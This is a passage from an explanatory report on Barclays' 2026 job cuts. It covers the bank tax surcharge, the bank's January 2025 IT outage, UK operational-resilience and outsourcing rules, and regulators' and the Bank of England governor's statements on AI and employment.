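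The industry drew the clearest link between bank tax and jobs, but as an argument against higher taxes. Postings argued that "International firms decide where to deploy capital and create jobs", and that stable taxes help to attract them. Higher taxes could well discourage a bank from expanding in Britain. But Barclays planned its 2026 cuts while the surcharge was still 3%, so a low rate did not protect those jobs.

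The increase is also too small to explain the cuts. Barclays does not pay the surcharge on all its worldwide profits. If, for illustration, £5bn a year of its profit were subject to UK tax, three extra percentage points would cost it about £150m a year, far less than the £1.1bn of gross savings it expects in 2027. Unions were calling for a tax rise so openly that the bank may have expected one by July, when it first told investors about the extra restructuring, but its cost plan dates from February.

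The higher surcharge will also do almost nothing to discourage further cuts, because it only slightly reduces what a bank gains from them. If a bank saves £100,000 a year by removing a post in Britain, it keeps £72,000 after tax at the old combined rate of 28% and £69,000 at the new rate of 31%. That £3,000 difference disappears when the increase ends.

Banks will pay the higher surcharge at the same rate whether or not they keep their developers. A tax designed to influence job cuts would have to treat a bank that retrains its staff differently from one that dismisses them. The government could offer a lower rate to employers that redeploy people, or put some of the revenue into a retraining fund, like the one Indian employers must pay into for each worker they retrench. EY's summary of the Budget's tax measures lists nothing of this kind.

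## What financial regulators said and what they can do

Regulators can influence a bank's staffing more directly than a tax can, but only if too few staff would put customers or the financial system at risk. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound and well run. The Bank also sets interest rates and, partly through its Financial Policy Committee, watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.

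None of the three appears to have commented publicly on Barclays' job cuts by early December. News reports of the cuts quoted none of them, although a brief remark in a speech or in evidence to MPs could have gone unreported. Their silence is unsurprising, because a British bank does not need a regulator's approval to make staff redundant. Supervisors also tend to raise concerns with banks in private, and the law restricts what they can disclose about a particular firm. The PRA may have privately asked Barclays how it will run its systems with fewer developers.

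### The outage of January and February 2025

A computer failure at Barclays 21 months before the announcement suggests what could worry a regulator about the cuts. Barclays (2025) described it in a letter to the Treasury Committee, the MPs who examine financial policy. At about 9.48am on Friday 31 January, a software fault began to slow the mainframe, the central system that handles the bank's UK deposits, overdrafts and debit cards. The app and online banking came back at 1.30am on Saturday, but customers had trouble again from 8am. Barclays had largely fixed the problems by midday, about 26 hours after they began.

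On the Friday, 5% of login attempts failed, as did 56% of the payments customers tried to make after logging in. Debit cards and cash machines mostly kept working. Three times as many people as usual rang the bank, and callers gave up about five times as often as normal.

Vim Maru of Barclays UK sent the committee fuller figures in April. Maru (2025) wrote that the outage had affected 12% of retail and business customers, a further 1% whom the bank had recorded as vulnerable, and 45% of corporate bank clients. If the first two percentages apply to the bank's roughly 13 million digitally active UK customers, the outage affected about 1.7 million of them.

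Barclays expected to pay its UK customers between £5m and £7.5m for distress and inconvenience, or roughly £3 to £4.50 each for 1.7 million customers. The higher total would fund only 75 jobs for a year, assuming £100,000 per job. Compensation this small gives a bank little financial reason to keep spare staff in case its systems fail.

The committee had asked nine banks on 10 February about their recent IT failures (Wise, 2025, *MPs quiz bank bosses over scale of IT failures after Barclays outage*). The banks reported at least 158 incidents and 803 hours of outages in about two years (Financial Institutions News, 2025, *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years*). Barclays reported 93 hours, close to the average of 89, but its total excludes the outage of 31 January.

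Financial Institutions News also put Barclays' possible compensation for all its outages at up to £12.5m. That total is out of date because it included up to £5m for the earlier incidents, a figure Maru later cut to about £102,000. The corrected maximum is about £7.6m.

### Whether fewer staff would make outages worse

Barclays traced the outage to the mainframe's operating system, ruled out a cyber attack and received a software fix from the mainframe's supplier three weeks later. It did not blame a shortage of staff in either of its letters. The fact that the outage came after the 2023 job cuts is not evidence that the cuts contributed to it.

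The earlier incidents are better evidence of the risks of cutting technology staff. Of the 33 that Barclays had reported to the FCA since January 2023, it attributed 12 to changes in its technology, 10 to operational error and seven to suppliers, which leaves four without a stated cause. In April 2024, for example, a defect in the bank's own code stopped some customers moving money into their ISAs (tax-free savings accounts) for 12 hours.

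If technology changes are the most common cause of failures, the timing of Barclays' cuts matters. Merging the corporate clients' online platforms is a large change that could go wrong, so cutting developers afterwards is safer than cutting them during the work. Barclays has not said whether it is cutting them during or after the merging of the platforms.

Customer service staff matter too, because they deal with the consequences of an outage. By the Monday after the outage, Barclays had 1,100 extra employees helping customers, which it achieved through overtime, weekend work and postponing less urgent work. Branches had about 18% more visitors than on a typical day.

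The 10% fall in calls that Cross reported in October 2026 is a poor guide to how many people the bank would need in another outage. Suppose a call centre is staffed to answer 100 calls an hour and receives 300 when the app fails. If normal demand falls to 90 and the bank cuts staff to match, 300 people may still ring during an outage, but the centre can answer only 90 of them instead of 100. Better tools might make up the difference, but only if they keep working. The January 2025 fault also disrupted the automated phone service and the systems staff used to help customers.

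### Rules that could limit the cuts

No financial rule sets a minimum number of staff for a bank. Regulators can act if cuts leave a bank unable to meet its obligations, and in some cases they can act before anything fails.

The rules on operational resilience require a bank to identify its important services, such as payments, and set a limit on how long each could be disrupted before causing intolerable harm. Since 31 March 2025, two months after the outage, banks have had to be able to stay within those limits in a severe but plausible crisis. If a bank with a 24-hour limit for restoring payments dismissed the few engineers who understood an old system, and the next repair took 30 hours instead of the usual 15, the dismissals would have caused it to breach the limit. The FCA and PRA could demand a plan to correct the problem, order an independent review at the bank's expense or fine the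 bank. They could also demand the plan or the review before any breach, if a test showed that too few engineers remained.

A bank that outsources work stays responsible for it and must keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier. A bank that replaced its developers with an outside firm could breach this requirement if none of its remaining staff could recognise a faulty update. The rules also cover work done by other companies in the same group, so they could apply if Barclays moved tasks from its British bank to its own staff in India. Regulators expect banks to notify them before outsourcing anything important. They can object at that point, although the notice is not a request for permission.

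Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives are personally responsible for particular parts of a bank. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, a regulator can fine the executive for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In the most serious cases, it can ban them from such jobs. An executive would be in a weak position if they cut an operations team after engineers had warned in writing that nobody could run a recovery. Testing the recovery plan with the smaller team before making the cuts would give an executive a good defence, even if a system later failed.

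The regulators have punished both a bank and an executive over a failed technology project. In 2018 TSB, another British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65m in December 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over his supervision of the outsourced work. The bank's fine was more than six times the maximum compensation Barclays expected to pay for its outage, so it is a stronger deterrent. But it came over four years after the failure, and a penalty that slow could not alter job cuts due to finish in December 2026.

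The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. A bank with too few call centre staff might breach it by leaving a bereaved customer on hold for an hour, or by leaving people who cannot use an app with no practical way to get help. The FCA could fine the bank and order it to make improvements or pay compensation. The duty does not protect large companies, although the 2025 outage affected a much higher proportion of Barclays' corporate clients than of its retail customers.

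### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Nine months before Barclays announced the cuts, MPs accused the authorities of doing too little about AI. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, argued that a "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to Linklaters. The committee wanted the FCA to explain more clearly how its existing rules apply to AI, and called on the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for shocks caused by AI.

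The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all rejected the "wait and see" description and said existing rules cover AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a detailed defence in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She cited the Bank's 2023 principles on managing model risk, its regular survey of how firms use AI and a series of meetings with banks. The PRA had also made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026, so its supervisors have clear grounds to ask Barclays about the cuts.

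Breeden accepted part of what the committee wanted on stress tests. The Bank was studying how AI might affect the economy and markets and would use the results to broaden its general stress tests, but she did not promise a separate test for AI. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

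The committee had also asked the Treasury to designate the largest AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let the financial regulators oversee them directly instead of relying on each bank to do it. The Treasury had designated none by April but expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

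Breeden's letter covers trading, cyber attacks, credit markets and dependence on AI suppliers, but does not mention job losses at banks. Of these concerns, dependence on suppliers is the most relevant to the Barclays cuts. If eight developers with a coding assistant do the work of ten, and the assistant becomes unavailable, the bank has about 80% of the capacity it had before it adopted the tool. The loss would matter most if the assistant failed during an outage of the bank's own systems.

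The FCA had asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. It published his findings on 6 July as *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). Mills judged the existing framework sound and did not propose a separate rulebook for AI, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm expected the FCA to publish a guide to good and poor practice later in the year. It also asked what would happen to the framework once no person was checking an AI system's decisions. Job cuts could bring this about sooner if they remove the staff who do the checking.

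### The governor's remarks on AI and jobs

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has spoken about AI and employment several times, but he made his main remarks before the Barclays announcement. On 19 December 2025 he told BBC Radio 4 that AI was likely to displace British workers even as it made the country more productive. Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025) called this his starkest warning yet. Bailey was also concerned that AI could interrupt the supply of junior staff who gain experience and move into senior posts.

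Like Narayan ten months later, he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which he said "didn't cause mass unemployment, but it did displace people from jobs", according to AJ Bell's *UK needs to be prepared for displacement of jobs due to AI*. In February 2024 he had told the BBC that he did not expect AI to destroy jobs on a mass scale, because economies adapt (Hogg, 2024). The two statements differ more in tone than in forecast, since an economy can adapt even if some displaced workers never recover.

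Bailey returned to the subject in Sheffield on 21 May 2026, describing AI as probably the next "general-purpose technology", meaning one that changes most industries, as electricity did. In *Can AI make cutlery?*, Bailey (2026) said that the gains might take time and that the effects on jobs were uncertain, which made investment in skills essential. He expected sizeable changes to the structure of the jobs market but did not know when or how they would come, according to Central Banking's *AI will transform growth and employment structure*. Graham's demand that Barclays retrain its staff fits that advice, though Bailey did not direct it at any particular employer.

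The Bank published further remarks by Bailey on 9 November, 18 days after Barclays announced the cuts. Press reports on the remarks focused on investment, not employment. Bailey said AI spending was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, but could threaten financial stability if profits came late or the public lost trust in the technology, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

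The Bank of England has little power over the displacement Bailey described. If AI raised unemployment across the country and inflation was low enough, the Bank could cut interest rates to encourage spending and hiring. Lower rates might help a former Barclays developer find work elsewhere, but they would not give Barclays a reason to keep the job.
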